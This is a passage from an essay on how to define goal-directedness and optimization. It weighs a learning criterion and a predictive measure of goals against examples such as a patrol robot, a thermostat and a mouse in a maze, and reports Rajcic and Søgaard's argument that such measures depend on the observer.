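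The long review beneath *The ground of optimization* proposes learning as the missing requirement. The reviewer argues that an agent must be able to steer any of a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer warns, a discussion of dangerous optimizers would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies.

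Gas spreads out in any box without learning anything, but this isn't a counterexample, because an even spread takes no work in an ordinary box. In a column several kilometres tall, where it would take work, gas stays denser at the bottom. The jammed door tests the patrol robot in the same way. A robot that keeps choosing rooms with equal probability spends 33% of its time in A, 40% in B and 27% in C. A robot that detects the change can restore the old pattern exactly by trying the door to C on two thirds of its steps in B and going to A on the rest. This criterion separates the cases better than the others do, but it is demanding. An ordinary thermostat works in many houses and all kinds of weather through feedback alone, and under the reviewer's definition it would be an optimizer but not an agent.

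### Goals as a way of predicting

Another approach is to ignore the mechanism and test whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Matt MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this function" predicts it well. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores high, and one that moves completely at random gets the minimum score.

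That makes the measure a poor fit for goals defined as distributions. The random patrol chooses its rooms completely at random, so it gets the minimum score for every utility function, even though it keeps its target distribution as well as any memoryless robot can. The clockwise patrol divides its time among the rooms in the same way but scores high. The measure would work for the random patrol only if the utility could depend on the probabilities of the robot's choices, as the bonus in soft actor-critic does.

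Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, a wandering mouse and a cheese-seeking one behave alike. And if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, everything the mouse does is equally good at reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole still depends on how one sets up the model. A regime can also be unavoidable. When the rooms lie in a row and the robot has to keep moving, it spends half its time in the middle room whatever it does, so no observer should conclude that it wants to.

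Their more general point is that a system's behaviour may not show how finely to specify its goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. Similarly, the clockwise patrol gives every room equal time, an equal number of visits and short gaps between visits, and any of these could be its goal. Looking inside the system may not show which goal it has either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about larger systems, since the tasks were artificial and, as they acknowledge, the classifier may be at fault. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures capture how well a system fits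 the model someone uses to describe it.

The observer chooses the quantity, time scale, tolerance and reference distribution used to judge whether a system maintains a regime, and a different choice can reverse the answer. This makes the answer relative in the way that speed is relative to a frame of reference. If two people agree to measure the share of time a robot spends in each room over 300 steps, allow a tolerance of ten percentage points, and compare the result with the robot's default program, they will agree about whether the robot keeps up a patrol. They can still disagree about why. Jamming a door may settle that, but each test in a new building rules out only those goals that would have led to different behaviour there.
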